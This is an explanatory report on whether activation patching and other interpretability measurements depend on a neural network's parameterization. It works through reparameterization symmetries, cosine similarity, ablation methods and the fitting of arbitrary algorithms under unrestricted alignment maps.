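# Do the results of causal interventions depend on how a neural network is parameterized?

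## Background: patching a network, and the many ways to write the same network

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that are set during training. The weights determine the output for every input, but many different settings of the weights give exactly the same outputs. This matters for interpretability, which tries to explain how a trained network arrives at its outputs, because researchers in the field study the weights and the intermediate values the network computes. For example, the angle between two internal vectors can change when the same function is written with different weights.

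One response is to trust only claims tested by experiments on the network. The researcher changes something inside the network while it runs and observes the output. Whether such experiments avoid the problem depends on how they work.

### Inside a language model

A network computes in layers, each of which takes a list of numbers and produces another. These numbers are called activations, and the whole list at one point in the network is called a state or hidden state, which can be treated as a vector. A neuron is a single unit in a layer. It takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant (the bias) and applies a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

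Current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a starting vector for each. A series of blocks then updates these vectors, and each block adds its output to the vectors it received. The running sum at each token position is called the residual stream. Some blocks are small networks of neurons that work on each position separately. The others consist of attention heads, which move information between positions. A head computes a query vector at one position, and a key vector and a value vector at each position it can draw on. It turns the dot products of the query and keys into weights and uses them to average the values. It then multiplies this average by an output matrix and adds the result to the residual stream.

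At the end, an unembedding matrix turns the last hidden state into one score, called a logit, for each possible next token. The softmax function converts these logits into probabilities. Researchers often track the logit difference between two candidate answers because it determines the ratio of their probabilities. A difference of 2 makes one token e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable as the other.

### Activation patching on one pair of prompts

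Activation patching, also called an interchange intervention, copies internal values from one run of a network into another. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain it with an example from factual recall, asking which parts of a model are responsible for completing "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome".

1. Pick a second prompt that differs only in the fact of interest, here "The Louvre is in", whose answer is "Paris".
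2. Pick a site, meaning the part of the internal state to replace. It could be the residual stream at one layer and token position, the output of one attention head, or a single neuron.
3. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save the activations at the site. This is the source run.
4. Run the model on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite the site with the saved values and let the later layers compute as usual. This is the base run.
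5. Compare the logits for "Rome" and "Paris" with those of the unpatched base run, then repeat for other sites.

Suppose the logit for "Rome" minus the logit for "Paris" is +4 in the unpatched base run and −5 in the source run. If patching a site moves the base run's difference to −4, the site carries nearly all the information that distinguishes the two landmarks. If the difference only falls to +3.9, the site carries almost none of that information, or at least almost none that affects the output on its own.

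If a behavior needs two components at once, copying only one of them from a run that shows the behavior into a run that lacks it will not restore the behavior, although copying one in the other direction would break it. The choice of prompts also matters. Both prompts are English statements about where a landmark is, so the experiment cannot find the parts of the model that handle English or locations in general.

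### Replacing part of a state

Whole-site patching replaces everything at the site. Often the researcher wants less than that, because a state of several thousand numbers may hold many pieces of information mixed together. A subspace interchange replaces only some directions of the state:

h_new = h_b + P(h_s − h_b)

Here h_b is the state in the base run and h_s is the state in the source run. P is a projection, a matrix that keeps the component of a vector lying in a chosen subspace and removes the rest. The formula reduces to whole-site patching when P is the identity matrix, and to patching a single neuron when P keeps a single coordinate.

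*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives a two-neuron example in which the result of patching depends on the choice of directions. The network computes the logical AND of two inputs. It rotates the input vector (x₁, x₂) by 20 degrees to get its hidden state, adds the two hidden values, subtracts 1.8, and outputs "true" if the result is positive. A simple algorithm for AND stores each input separately and then combines them. If the base input is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1), replacing the algorithm's stored first input with the source's value changes its output from false to true. The network's hidden states for these inputs are about (−0.34, 0.94) and (0.60, 1.28). Patching the first neuron gives (0.60, 0.94) and a result of −0.26, which is still false. Patching along the direction (0.94,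 0.34), where the rotation put the first input, gives (0.60, 1.28) and a result of +0.08, which is true and matches the algorithm. The network does store its two inputs separately, but along these rotated directions rather than in individual neurons.

In a large network nobody knows the right directions in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced with this example, finds them by gradient descent. The researcher specifies a candidate algorithm and uses it to compute what each interchange should produce. DAS then adjusts a rotation of the state, with the network's weights frozen, so that interchanges in the rotated coordinates produce those outputs as often as possible. The score, called interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), is the share of interventions after which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction. On a task that asks whether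 two pairs of objects stand in the same relation (both equal or both unequal), the best learned rotation reached an IIA of 1.00, while the best match from a brute-force search through groups of neurons reached 0.60.

The theory behind the score is causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network when intervening on the network and translating the result into the algorithm's terms gives the same answer as translating first and then intervening on the algorithm. The translation needs an alignment map, which is an invertible function that re-codes the network's states into coordinates matched to the algorithm's variables. In DAS this map is a rotation. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) allows any invertible re-coding and describes many interpretability methods, including activation patching, in the same terms.

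### One function, many sets of weights

A reparameterization changes a network's weights or internal coordinates without changing its input-output function. Usually it applies an invertible map to the states at some site, and the layers that read the site undo the map. The operations between the site and the next set of weights determine which maps the network allows.

The oldest examples involve neurons. Reordering the neurons of a layer, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the function the network computes. With ReLU, one can also rescale neurons, because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for any positive c. Take a network that computes y = 2·ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(3x − 1). At x = 2, the two neurons have activations 3 and 5, and y = 6 − 5 = 1. If we multiply the second neuron's incoming weight and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10, its activation becomes 50, but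 y = 6 − 0.1 × 50 = 1 as before. The factor has to be positive because with c = −1 the neuron would output 0 at this input, and y would be 6. Many recent models use gated neurons instead, in which one linear signal multiplies another that has passed through a nonlinearity. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, explains that one can scale the linear signal in these neurons and leave the gate alone. In general, one cannot mix neurons with each other, since ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, and this is one reason to think that individual neurons may be special.

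The residual stream has no such coordinate-by-coordinate nonlinearity, so it can be rewritten in many more ways. Before each block reads the stream, most recent models apply RMSNorm, which divides the vector by its length (up to a constant) and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. Rotations preserve length, so rotating the stream, dividing by its length, and rotating back gives the same vector as dividing alone. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, call this computational invariance and prove it for the whole model. For any orthogonal matrix Q (a rotation, possibly with a reflection), every state h can be replaced by Qh. The starting vectors and every matrix that writes to the stream are multiplied by Q, and every matrix that reads from it, including the unembedding, is multiplied by the inverse Qᵀ. Q must be the same throughout because the blocks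 add their outputs into one running sum.

RMSNorm's gains can make a rotated network disagree with the original. Let h = (3, 4), which RMSNorm without gains turns into (0.6, 0.8), ignoring a constant factor of √2. A rotation that sends h to (5, 0) gives (1, 0) after normalizing, and rotating back returns (0.6, 0.8). With gains of 2 and 1, the original network gets (1.2, 0.8), but the rotated one gets (2, 0), which rotates back to (1.2, 1.6). Multiplying the gains into the next layer's weights before rotating avoids this mismatch and doesn't change what the network computes.

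An older normalization, LayerNorm, also subtracts the mean of the coordinates. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal, so rotating before LayerNorm generally gives a different result from rotating after it. One can use only rotations that leave this direction fixed, or move the mean subtraction into the neighboring weights and convert the model to RMSNorm, as Ashkboos and colleagues do. SliceGPT uses rotations to line up the coordinates with the directions in which the states vary most, then deletes the coordinates that matter least. The rotation is exact, but the deletion is an approximation. SliceGPT removed up to 25% of the parameters of LLAMA-2 70B, an open language model, while keeping 99% of its performance on tasks it had no further training for.

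The same attention head can also be written with different weights. A head uses its queries and keys only through their dot products, so multiplying every query by an invertible matrix A and every key by the inverse transpose of A leaves its output unchanged. For example, q = (1, 2) and k = (3, 1) have dot product 5. If A adds the second coordinate to the first, q becomes (3, 2), k becomes (3, −2), and the dot product is still 9 − 4 = 5. Similarly, the values can be multiplied by an invertible matrix B if the output matrix absorbs B⁻¹. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, describe these changes and reordering the heads as the only ones that preserve the function of a standard attention layer, apart from exceptional weight settings.

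Wang and Wang (2026), in *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures*, count over 1.1 million redundant dimensions in a transformer with 110 million parameters. The usual layout at that size has 12 layers of 12 heads, with 64 coordinates per head. Two free 64 × 64 matrices per head give 12 × 12 × 2 × 64² = 1,179,648 redundant dimensions. In their tests on trained GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, permitted changes preserved the outputs to machine precision, and changes outside the permitted set produced large errors.

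Most newer models have less freedom here because they use rotary position encoding, which represents the distance between two tokens by rotating queries and keys, two coordinates at a time, through angles that depend on position. The matrix A now has to commute with all those rotations. Tran and colleagues prove that this leaves only a rotation and a scaling within each pair of coordinates, so a head with 64 coordinates keeps 64 free numbers for its queries and keys instead of 4,096. The value-output freedom is unchanged. In many models, groups of heads also share one set of keys, so all heads in a group have to change together. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) calculates that, for H heads of D coordinates in G groups, the two constraints together reduce the query-key freedom from H·D² numbers per layer to G·D. With 32 heads of 128 coordinates in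 8 groups, it falls from 524,288 to 1,024.

The simplest case is at the end of the network. After the final normalization, only the unembedding matrix W acts on the hidden state h. Replacing h with Dh and W with WD⁻¹ therefore leaves the output unchanged for any invertible matrix D, since WD⁻¹Dh = Wh.

### A cosine similarity that changes while the outputs do not

Cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, is probably the most common measure of how similarly a network represents two things. It ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means the vectors are at right angles. Suppose two prompts produce the final states u = (1, 1) and v = (1, −1), whose cosine similarity is 0. Let the unembedding rows for two tokens be (2, 1) and (1, 3). The logits are then 3 and 4 for the first prompt, and 1 and −2 for the second.

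If we stretch the first coordinate by 3, the states become (3, 1) and (3, −1), and the unembedding rows become (2/3, 1) and (1/3, 3). The logits are still 3 and 4 for the first prompt, and 1 and −2 for the second. But the cosine similarity between the states is now 8/10 = 0.8, so two prompts that looked unrelated in the first network look close in this one, even though both networks give the same outputs on every input.

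*Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (Cain, 2026) shows that, in general, the new similarity is the old formula with each dot product uᵀv replaced by uᵀDᵀDv. Cain also measured the effect in small trained networks. In a classifier of handwritten digits, one such change left every prediction the same but shifted the cosine similarity between pairs of hidden states by 0.13 on average. Cain also compared each state's ten most similar states before and after the change. The overlap (shared neighbors divided by all neighbors on either list) averaged 0.72, which corresponds to one or two of the ten being different. An image classifier showed a smaller average shift, 0.05, with about the same overlap. The algebra holds for networks of any size, but the particular numbers deserve little weight because these networks are tiny and the size of the shift depends on how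 strongly D stretches the space.

The problem predates this work. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) studies simple recommender models, which represent users and items as vectors and train on the dot products between them. Under one common training objective, the axes can be rescaled freely. For a model of full rank, one choice of scale makes the cosine similarity between any two different items zero. A second objective, which penalizes the size of the user and item vectors separately, fixes the scale and makes the similarities unique. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) generalizes the second case and concludes that cosine similarity is a sound measure of learned vectors if training constrains their lengths.

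Cosine similarity can still be meaningful. Rotations preserve angles, so the cosine similarity between two residual-stream states is the same after any rotation in the SliceGPT family. The last hidden state permits a larger set of changes, some of which alter cosine similarity. Whether a measurement is invariant therefore depends on which changes are permitted at the site where it is taken.

Even a rotation can change some measurements. In *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, Karasan (2026) examined a standard way to estimate how many dimensions a set of states occupies. The method compares the variance along the main directions with what remains after shuffling each coordinate separately. Rotation preserves the original variances but changes the effect of the shuffling. In a controlled comparison across five language models, the estimate changed for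 1,141 of 1,200 texts after a rotation that preserved the model's function.

### When two models behave identically

So far we have started with a network and written the same function differently. We can also start with two models that give identical outputs and ask how different their internals can be.

Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, answer this for the final layer. Take two models that produce the same logits on every input under comparison, each by multiplying its last hidden state by an unembedding matrix. Assume that

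- the two last hidden states have the same number of coordinates, d;
- the first model's hidden states span the whole d-dimensional space, so that no direction goes unused;
- both unembedding matrices have rank d, so that no direction of the hidden state is invisible in the logits.

Then exactly one invertible matrix turns the first model's final states into the second's, and the second model's unembedding matrix is the first's multiplied on the right by the inverse of that matrix. To prove this, we pick d tokens whose unembedding rows in the first model are linearly independent and stack those rows into a square matrix L. The second model's rows for the same tokens form a matrix V, which is also invertible under the assumptions. Because the models' logits are equal, V·h₂ = L·h₁ for every input, so h₂ = V⁻¹L·h₁.

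If the unembedding includes biases, one model's states may also be shifted by a constant vector, which the biases cancel, so the relation is affine (an invertible matrix plus a shift). If only the probabilities agree and not the logits, a similar result holds under a slightly stronger spanning condition, because adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax output. If the logits differ by at most ε² in mean square, a linear map approximately aligns the states, with a mean squared error of at most ε²/σ². Here σ is a lower bound on the factor by which the second model's unembedding matrix scales the length of any vector. The guarantee is weak if the matrix shrinks vectors in some direction almost to zero.

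At the final layer, then, the choice of D is the only freedom, up to a shift. Even if two such models come from different training runs and have different architectures, their last hidden states hold the same information in different coordinates. Nothing comparable holds for earlier layers, where two models can reach the same answers through different intermediate steps. Lee and Kondor expect the middle layers to have weaker or only approximate symmetries.

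Because of this redundancy, Karasan requires anyone who presents a measurement as a property of the function a model computes to show that it stays the same under every reparameterization the architecture allows. The cosine similarity of two final states fails that test. A patching result seems more likely to pass, since the researcher reads it off the logits, which by definition do not change. But the formula for a subspace interchange contains a projection, which the researcher has to choose in some set of coordinates. This leaves open which claims about the inside of a network depend on the coordinates used to write it down.

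## The view that interventions give the invariant standard

A patching result is the output a network gives on a base input when the state at one site is replaced with that site's state from a source input. This description involves no angles, lengths or axes, which is why, on this view, interventions are the right standard of evidence. Researchers may get ideas from cosine similarities or from reading weights, but a claim about how the network works should be accepted only once an intervention has confirmed it. The argument for this view begins with a short proof that patching results don't depend on the choice of coordinates.

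### Why the coordinates cancel

Suppose we split the network at a site. Let f(x) be the state at the site on input x, and let r(x) be everything the later layers use that doesn't pass through the site, such as the states at other token positions. If g is the rest of the network, the output on x is g(f(x), r(x)), and whole-site patching with base b and source s gives g(f(s), r(b)).

Now re-code the site with any invertible map φ. The state becomes φ(f(x)), and the later layers apply φ⁻¹ before doing anything else with it. The proof, worked out here from these definitions, takes three lines:

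1. The source run now supplies the re-coded state φ(f(s)).
2. The later layers undo the re-coding: φ⁻¹(φ(f(s))) = f(s).
3. The patched output is therefore g(f(s), r(b)), as before.

The proof also holds for nonlinear maps. Suppose the site holds two numbers, h₁ and h₂, a third number r bypasses it, and the output is h₁h₂ + r. If the base state is (1, 2) with r = 10 and the source state is (3, 5), replacing the base state with the source state gives 3 × 5 + 10 = 25. Now re-code the state as (h₁³, h₂ + h₁²), which turns the source state into (27, 14). The later layers, adjusted to undo the re-coding, take the cube root of 27 to get 3, subtract 3² from 14 to get 5, and output 25 again. No standard transformer could absorb this map into its weights exactly, but the proof still covers it. The proof also covers any score computed from patched outputs, such as interchange intervention accuracy,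 as long as the interventions correspond.

Stretching one coordinate changed the cosine similarity of the two final hidden states in the earlier example from 0 to 0.8, but patching the second state into the first run gives logits of 1 and −2 both before and after the stretch. Nothing bypasses the final hidden state, though, so this patch only reproduces the source run's output, which we already knew. We learn something new from whole-site patching only when part of the base run can still affect the output.

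Patching the usual sites in transformers leaves part of the base run in place, and the reparameterizations that transformers allow satisfy the proof's conditions at those sites. A rotation of the residual stream acts on each token position separately, and the later layers undo it at every position, so patching the whole stream at one position gives the same result after the rotation. The matrices that re-code a head's values don't mix them with another head's values. Rescaling a neuron changes its activation in both runs, and its outgoing weight compensates. Reordering neurons or heads changes only their labels. But patching a single coordinate of the residual stream can give a different result after a rotation, because the rotation mixes that coordinate with the others.

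### Re-coding in the theory of causal abstraction

In their theory of causal abstraction, Geiger and colleagues prove a more general result. They treat a network as a causal model, a set of variables with a mechanism for computing each one. Any one-to-one map τ from settings of the old variables to settings of new ones defines a new model. The new model translates the settings of its variables back into settings of the old ones, runs the old mechanisms, and translates the result forward. They call this a bijective translation and regard the two models as equivalent descriptions of one causal system.

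Their theorem concerns interventions that fix some of the new variables. Each such intervention has a counterpart in the old model, and the two produce the same settings once those of one model are translated into the variables of the other. The key step in the proof is again that τ and its inverse cancel.

Their example is a version of the AND network from the background section, with the inputs rotated by 20 degrees the other way. Undoing the rotation gives a model whose two hidden variables are the two inputs, and whose output is true when they add up to 2. With inputs (0, 1), changing the first hidden variable from 0 to 1 intervenes on one variable in the new model, but the matching intervention in the old model changes both neurons, from (0.34, 0.94) to (1.28, 0.60). The theorem guarantees that a matching intervention exists, but that intervention may involve different units. When an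 intervention replaces a whole site, the matching intervention also replaces the whole site, which is why the three-line proof is so simple.

Geiger and colleagues use this freedom to define a set of features as any set of variables that a bijective translation can produce and that behave as separate parts under intervention. Setting two different features must give the same result in either order, and setting the same feature twice must leave only the later value. The digits of a whole number meet these conditions. Geiger and colleagues show that one can set the tens digit without changing the units digit, even when the model stores the number as a single variable.

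They also don't assume that features are directions in space, citing "onion" representations, which other researchers found in simple recurrent networks and which linear methods can't separate. They treat the usefulness of a decomposition as an empirical hypothesis that experiments can refute. This is one of the purest forms of the view, since researchers may use any coordinates and judge them by intervening. It is less clear how much interventions can establish, because with no limit on the map, almost any algorithm can be fitted to almost any network.

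### The demand for invariant explanations

The proof shows that interventions have a certain invariance, but not that explanations ought to have it. The argument that they should has a separate history.

In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) called the redundancy of weights a central problem for reverse engineering because it obscures what a network computes. To address this, they looked for a representation of the network that stays the same across equivalent settings of the weights.

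They also expected trained networks to have more redundancy than their architecture alone creates. Singular learning theory, a statistical theory of models with redundant parameters, predicts that learning favors solutions with many equivalent solutions nearby, and that these generalize better. Bushnaq and colleagues identified three sources of redundancy: linearly dependent activations in a layer, linearly dependent gradients passed back to a layer, and ReLU neurons that fire on exactly the same inputs.

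To measure the total, they take the average squared difference between the outputs of an altered network and those of the original on the training data. They then measure how quickly the volume of weight settings that keep this difference within a tolerance ε shrinks as ε shrinks. If the volume is proportional to ε^λ, the effective number of parameters is 2λ. In the simplest case, this equals the ordinary number of parameters minus the number of directions in which the weights can change without affecting these outputs.

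The effective number of parameters can depend on the tolerance. Bushnaq and colleagues illustrate this with a single parameter w and a loss of c²w² + w⁴, where c is very small. The w⁴ term dominates at a loose tolerance, giving an effective count of one half, but the c²w² term dominates at a tight tolerance, giving a count of one. They conjecture that a fully invariant description of a network would need exactly the effective number of parameters, but they leave the choice of tolerance open. They also propose a practical technique, the Interaction Basis, which chooses coordinates that remove the redundancy due to dependent activations and gradients.

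*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) credits research on this kind of redundancy as its direct inspiration. Its method looks for directions in weight space such that as few as possible are needed for any one input and the rest can be removed. Both projects try to construct a better description of the network. The case for interventions is more modest. Their results are automatically invariant, but someone still has to turn those results into a description.

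Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, argue for invariance as a matter of principle. Their complaint is that existing definitions of interpretability give no way to test whether a model has it, or to design a model that does. They take their cue from the mathematician Felix Klein, who proposed classifying geometries by the transformations that preserve their properties. A definition in terms of symmetries can be checked, because one can apply the transformation and see whether the property survives. They propose four:

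- *Inference equivariance.* A user can predict the model's outputs. Translating the input into the user's terms and predicting there gives the same answer as running the model and translating its output.
- *Information invariance.* A much smaller summary of the input keeps everything the prediction needs.
- *Concept-closure invariance.* Translating between the model's terms and the user's preserves which objects a term applies to. "Black" may become "noir" but not "un".
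- *Structural invariance.* The model belongs to a class of functions the user can reason about. A model that computes a probabilistic exclusive-or passes for a researcher who can think in piecewise-linear functions, and fails for a student who can think only in linear ones.

Barbiero and colleagues anticipate the objection that interpretability can't have a universal definition because it depends on the user and the task. They answer that three of their four symmetries refer to a particular user, so the definition can be mathematical and still vary from person to person. They are willing to refine the list if somebody finds a property that the four don't capture. That is reasonable for a young field, but it makes the claim that symmetries suffice hard to refute.

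All four relate a model to a person, and none is about re-coding a network's hidden states. The version that bears on coordinates comes from critics of the proposal, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), who argue in *Position* that interpretability claims should be stated in the language of causal inference. In their summary of the symmetry view, if two internal descriptions are transformations of each other and produce the same behavior, any difference between their explanations comes from the interpreter's choice of representation and not from the model. This is probably the best argument for the standard, which whole-site patching meets for every invertible re-coding of the site.

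Joshi and colleagues object that Barbiero and colleagues don't say how violating a symmetry leads to concrete failures of existing methods. They also warn of a streetlight effect, in which researchers who privilege symmetries that suit human understanding may overlook structure that affects the model's behavior but doesn't respect those symmetries.

Both objections are stronger against the four human-centered symmetries than against invariance under re-coding. Violating this invariance creates a concrete problem, because a measured similarity can then change while every output stays the same. The permitted re-codings also depend on the architecture, not on what people find easy to think about.

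*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same authors, partly answers the complaint about concrete failures. It reduces the list to three symmetries and turns each into a constraint whose violation can be measured. The researchers then rate existing methods. By their rating, activation patching and causal abstraction meet none of the three, because both study a model after training and leave it free to compute its outputs from anything in its activations. They connect this to practical problems, including limited ability to steer models and a loss of accuracy when predictions are forced through extracted features. So these advocates of symmetry don't endorse interventions as the standard. They want a model whose outputs depend on concepts a person shares, which is a different goal from finding out how a given network works.

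Their measurements are not automatically invariant in this sense either. One of their scores tests whether the output depends only on the shared concepts, by measuring how much of the output's gradient lies outside the span of the concepts' gradients. Suppose the gradients are taken with respect to a hidden state with two coordinates, the output's gradient is (1, 1), and the only concept's gradient is (1, 0). The score is 0.5. Stretching the first coordinate by 3 changes the gradients to (1/3, 1) and (1/3, 0) and raises the score to 0.9, although the network still computes the same thing. (This is the report's own calculation.) The stretch would leave a score of zero unchanged, but it can change other scores.

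Joshi and colleagues rank interventions above correlations, but they limit what a patching result can show. If patching a set of components shifts the output, those components are sufficient to shift it, on average over the prompts tested. Other components might do the same, and the behavior might survive without the patched ones. They reviewed 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. One common pattern was describing a patching result with words such as "encodes" or "the circuit". Claims like these can go beyond the evidence even when the patching result is invariant.

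### Maps that mix the patched site with the rest

The proof assumes that the re-coding stays within the site. The next example, also worked out here, shows what happens when it doesn't. A layer has two units, x₁ and x₂, and the network outputs their sum. The base state is (1, 2), with output 3, and the source state is (5, 7), with output 12. Patching the whole layer gives 12 in any coordinates, while patching only the first unit gives 5 + 2 = 7 in these coordinates.

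Rotating the layer by 45 degrees makes its units hold (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₂ − x₁)/√2. The next layer recovers the output by multiplying the first unit by √2 and ignoring the second. The base state is now about (2.12, 0.71) and the source state about (8.49, 1.41).

| What is patched | Original units | Rotated units |
|---|---|---|
| The whole layer | 12 | 12 |
| The first unit only | 7 | 12 |
| The second unit only | 8 | 3 |

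Patching either unit changes the output of the original network, while in the rotated network only patching the first unit has an effect. Each set of results is correct for its own units, but "the first unit" refers to a different part of the computation in each network.

For a patching result to carry over, the map has to re-code the patched site and everything outside it separately. Keeping the patched unit unchanged isn't enough. If the first unit still holds x₁ but the second holds x₁ + x₂, which the next layer reads as the output, patching the first unit gives 3 instead of 7, because the second unit stays at its base value of 3.

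This limit affects any method that first finds a set of coordinates and then intervenes on one of them. Joshi and colleagues give the example of an autoencoder, a network trained to compress data and reconstruct it. If reconstruction is the only goal, any invertible remixing of its internal coordinates gives the same error if the decoder undoes the remixing. One solution might keep speech and music in separate coordinates while another with the same error blends them. Sparse autoencoders add a penalty that favors solutions with few coordinates active at once, but Joshi and colleagues point out that several sparse solutions can still score about equally well. The result of intervening on one learned coordinate is therefore ambiguous until the choice of coordinates is settled.

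### Networks that behave alike but are wired differently

Behaving the same on every input is a weaker condition than being related by a re-coding of the site, and it doesn't guarantee the same patching results. For example, a network could take an input x that is 0 or 1 and store it twice, as a = x and b = x. One version outputs a, another outputs b, and a third outputs the product ab. Without patching, all three output x for either input.

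Patching a alone from the run with x = 1 into the run with x = 0 gives a = 1 and b = 0, and the three versions output 1, 0 and 0. Patching a alone from x = 0 into x = 1 gives a = 0 and b = 1, and the outputs are 0, 1 and 0. The two experiments together distinguish all three versions. Patching both a and b at once would not, because each version would then output whatever it did in the source run.

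Swapping a and b turns the first version into the second, but the proof excludes this swap because it moves information from one site to another. The third version isn't a re-coding of the first even if we allow mixing, as long as each stored value can only be 0 or 1. Two of the four combinations of a and b make a equal to 1, but only one makes ab equal to 1, and no one-to-one relabeling of the combinations can turn two into one.

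Supporters of interventions can count this in their favor. Geiger and colleagues make a related point about LIME, which explains a model by fitting a simpler one to its outputs near a given input. LIME's explanations depend only on behavior, so two models that behave identically get the same explanation even if their insides differ. Geiger and colleagues conclude that LIME gives no meaningful information about the causal structure between input and output. A standard that couldn't distinguish a network that reads *a* from one that reads *b* would have the same defect.

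But it does mean giving up the broadest kind of invariance. In this example a and b are equal on every input, which is the simplest case of the linearly dependent activations that Bushnaq and colleagues count as redundancy. A network that outputs a, one that outputs b and one that outputs their average behave identically, so a description invariant to that redundancy would treat them as the same. Patching a from x = 1 into x = 0 gives outputs of 1, 0 and 0.5 respectively. No test can be invariant to every change that preserves behavior and also detect which stored copy the network uses. Single-site patching detects which copy is used, so its result is a property of the network up to re-coding, not of the function the network computes.

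### What replaces the original state

The replacement has so far always come from another run, but many experiments use other values, usually to remove information rather than transfer it. These are called ablations. Geiger and colleagues list four common kinds: setting the state to zero, setting it to its mean over a set of inputs, adding random noise, and resampling, which takes the state from a different input. Zeroing, mean ablation and resampling differ in which re-codings leave their results unchanged. The comparison below is derived here by applying the same requirement to each: if the original experiment inserts the value v, the re-coded experiment has to insert φ(v).

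Resampling always meets this requirement, because φ re-codes the other input's state along with everything else. Mean ablation meets it when the mean of the re-coded states equals the re-coded mean, which is true for every affine map, including shifts, but not always for other maps. Zero ablation meets it only if φ maps zero to zero, so it fails even when φ just shifts the origin.

Suppose a site holds one number h, the network outputs h, and three inputs give h = 1, 2 and 6. The table gives the output after each replacement, with the third input as the source for resampling.

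| Replacement | Original site | Site stores h + 4 | Site stores h³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampled from the third input | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Mean over the three inputs | 3 | 3 | about 4.2 |
| Zero | 0 | −4 | 0 |

In the last column, the stored values are 1, 8 and 216. Their mean is 75, and its cube root is about 4.2. Cubing doesn't affect zero ablation, because zero cubed is zero, so mean ablation isn't always better. It is better for the re-codings that transformers usually permit, since those are linear or affine. Adding random noise has a separate problem, because the same amount of noise can be large in one set of coordinates and small in another.

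Some transformers allow a shift of origin that leaves their output unchanged. In models such as GPT-2, each attention head adds a bias to its values, and the attention layer adds another bias to its output. The attention weights sum to 1, so adding a constant to every value adds that constant to the head's weighted average, and the output bias can cancel it. For example, if a head's average value is 3, the output weight is 2 and the output bias is 1, the layer outputs 2 × 3 + 1 = 7. Adding 5 to the value bias and subtracting 10 from the output bias still gives 2 × 8 − 9 = 7. But setting the head's average to zero makes the layer output 1 in the first version and −9 in the second.

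The importance of this head, as measured by zero ablation, therefore depends on how training happened to divide a constant between two biases. Replacing the average with its mean over a set of inputs, or with its value on another input, gives the same result in both versions. In models without these biases, the permitted re-codings of a head's values are linear, so zero ablation of the head is invariant too.

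## The view that invariance without limits leaves nothing to find

Most claims about what a network stores concern part of a site, so researchers have to choose coordinates, either by hand or with a method such as DAS. One way to keep the invariance of whole-site patching is to allow every choice of coordinates. An algorithm then counts as a description of a network if there is any invertible alignment map, however strange, under which interventions on the algorithm and the network have matching effects.

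This does make the search independent of coordinates, by the same cancellation as in whole-site patching. If the map φ aligns a network with an algorithm and somebody re-codes the states with ψ, then undoing ψ and applying φ aligns the re-coded network with that algorithm. Both networks therefore match exactly the same algorithms. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the same point about causal abstraction in general, but adds that agreement under matching interventions is not enough to locate each of the algorithm's variables in the network.

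*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, a network that solves a task matches every algorithm that solves it when the map between them is unrestricted. If those assumptions hold, we learn nothing from such a match that we couldn't learn from the network's ordinary outputs.

### How to fit any algorithm to any network

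The theorem concerns interchange interventions, so every patched value comes from a run on some input (possibly a run with patches of its own). The alignment map may re-code each layer in any invertible way, but it has to leave the network's inputs and outputs alone. The proof needs five assumptions:

1. *Countable inputs.* One could write the possible inputs in a list, even if the list never ends. This is true of text and of digital images.
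2. *Injective layers.* Different inputs produce different states at every layer. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random initial weights has this property with probability 1, ignoring rounding.
3. *Reachable outputs.* At every layer, each possible answer has some state that produces it, whether or not any input leads to that state.
4. *Compatible ordering.* The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own coordinate, in an order that respects which variables depend on which. Every layer also has at least one coordinate to spare.
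5. *The network solves the task.* Without interventions, its answers agree with the algorithm's on every input.

A toy network, which is not from the paper, shows how the construction works. It computes AND by storing its two inputs as the hidden state (x₁, x₂) and outputting "true" if they add up to more than 1.5. The algorithm we want to fit first checks whether the inputs are equal, stores the result as v, and outputs "true" if v is true and x₁ is 1. This also computes AND, but no part of the network checks for equality. We can fit the algorithm anyway:

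1. Number the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) from 1 to 4, and let the alignment map send the state for input k to the pair (k, k). Each coordinate now identifies the whole input.
2. Assign the first coordinate to v. An interchange with source j and base k produces the pair (j, k). If j and k differ, no ordinary input produces this pair, so we are still free to choose which hidden state it stands for.
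3. For each of the 12 mixed pairs, work out the algorithm's output and pick an unused hidden state that makes the network output the same. With base (1, 0) and source (0, 0), the algorithm takes v = true from the source and x₁ = 1 from the base, and outputs "true". So we let (1, 3) stand for the hidden state (2, 1), which adds up to 3. With base (1, 1) and source (0, 1), v is false, so we let (2, 4) stand for (0.2, 0.3).

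Three of the 12 pairs need a state that gives "true" and the other nine need one that gives "false". There are infinitely many unused states of both kinds. The finished map is basically a lookup table with the algorithm's answers written into it, and it has an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%.

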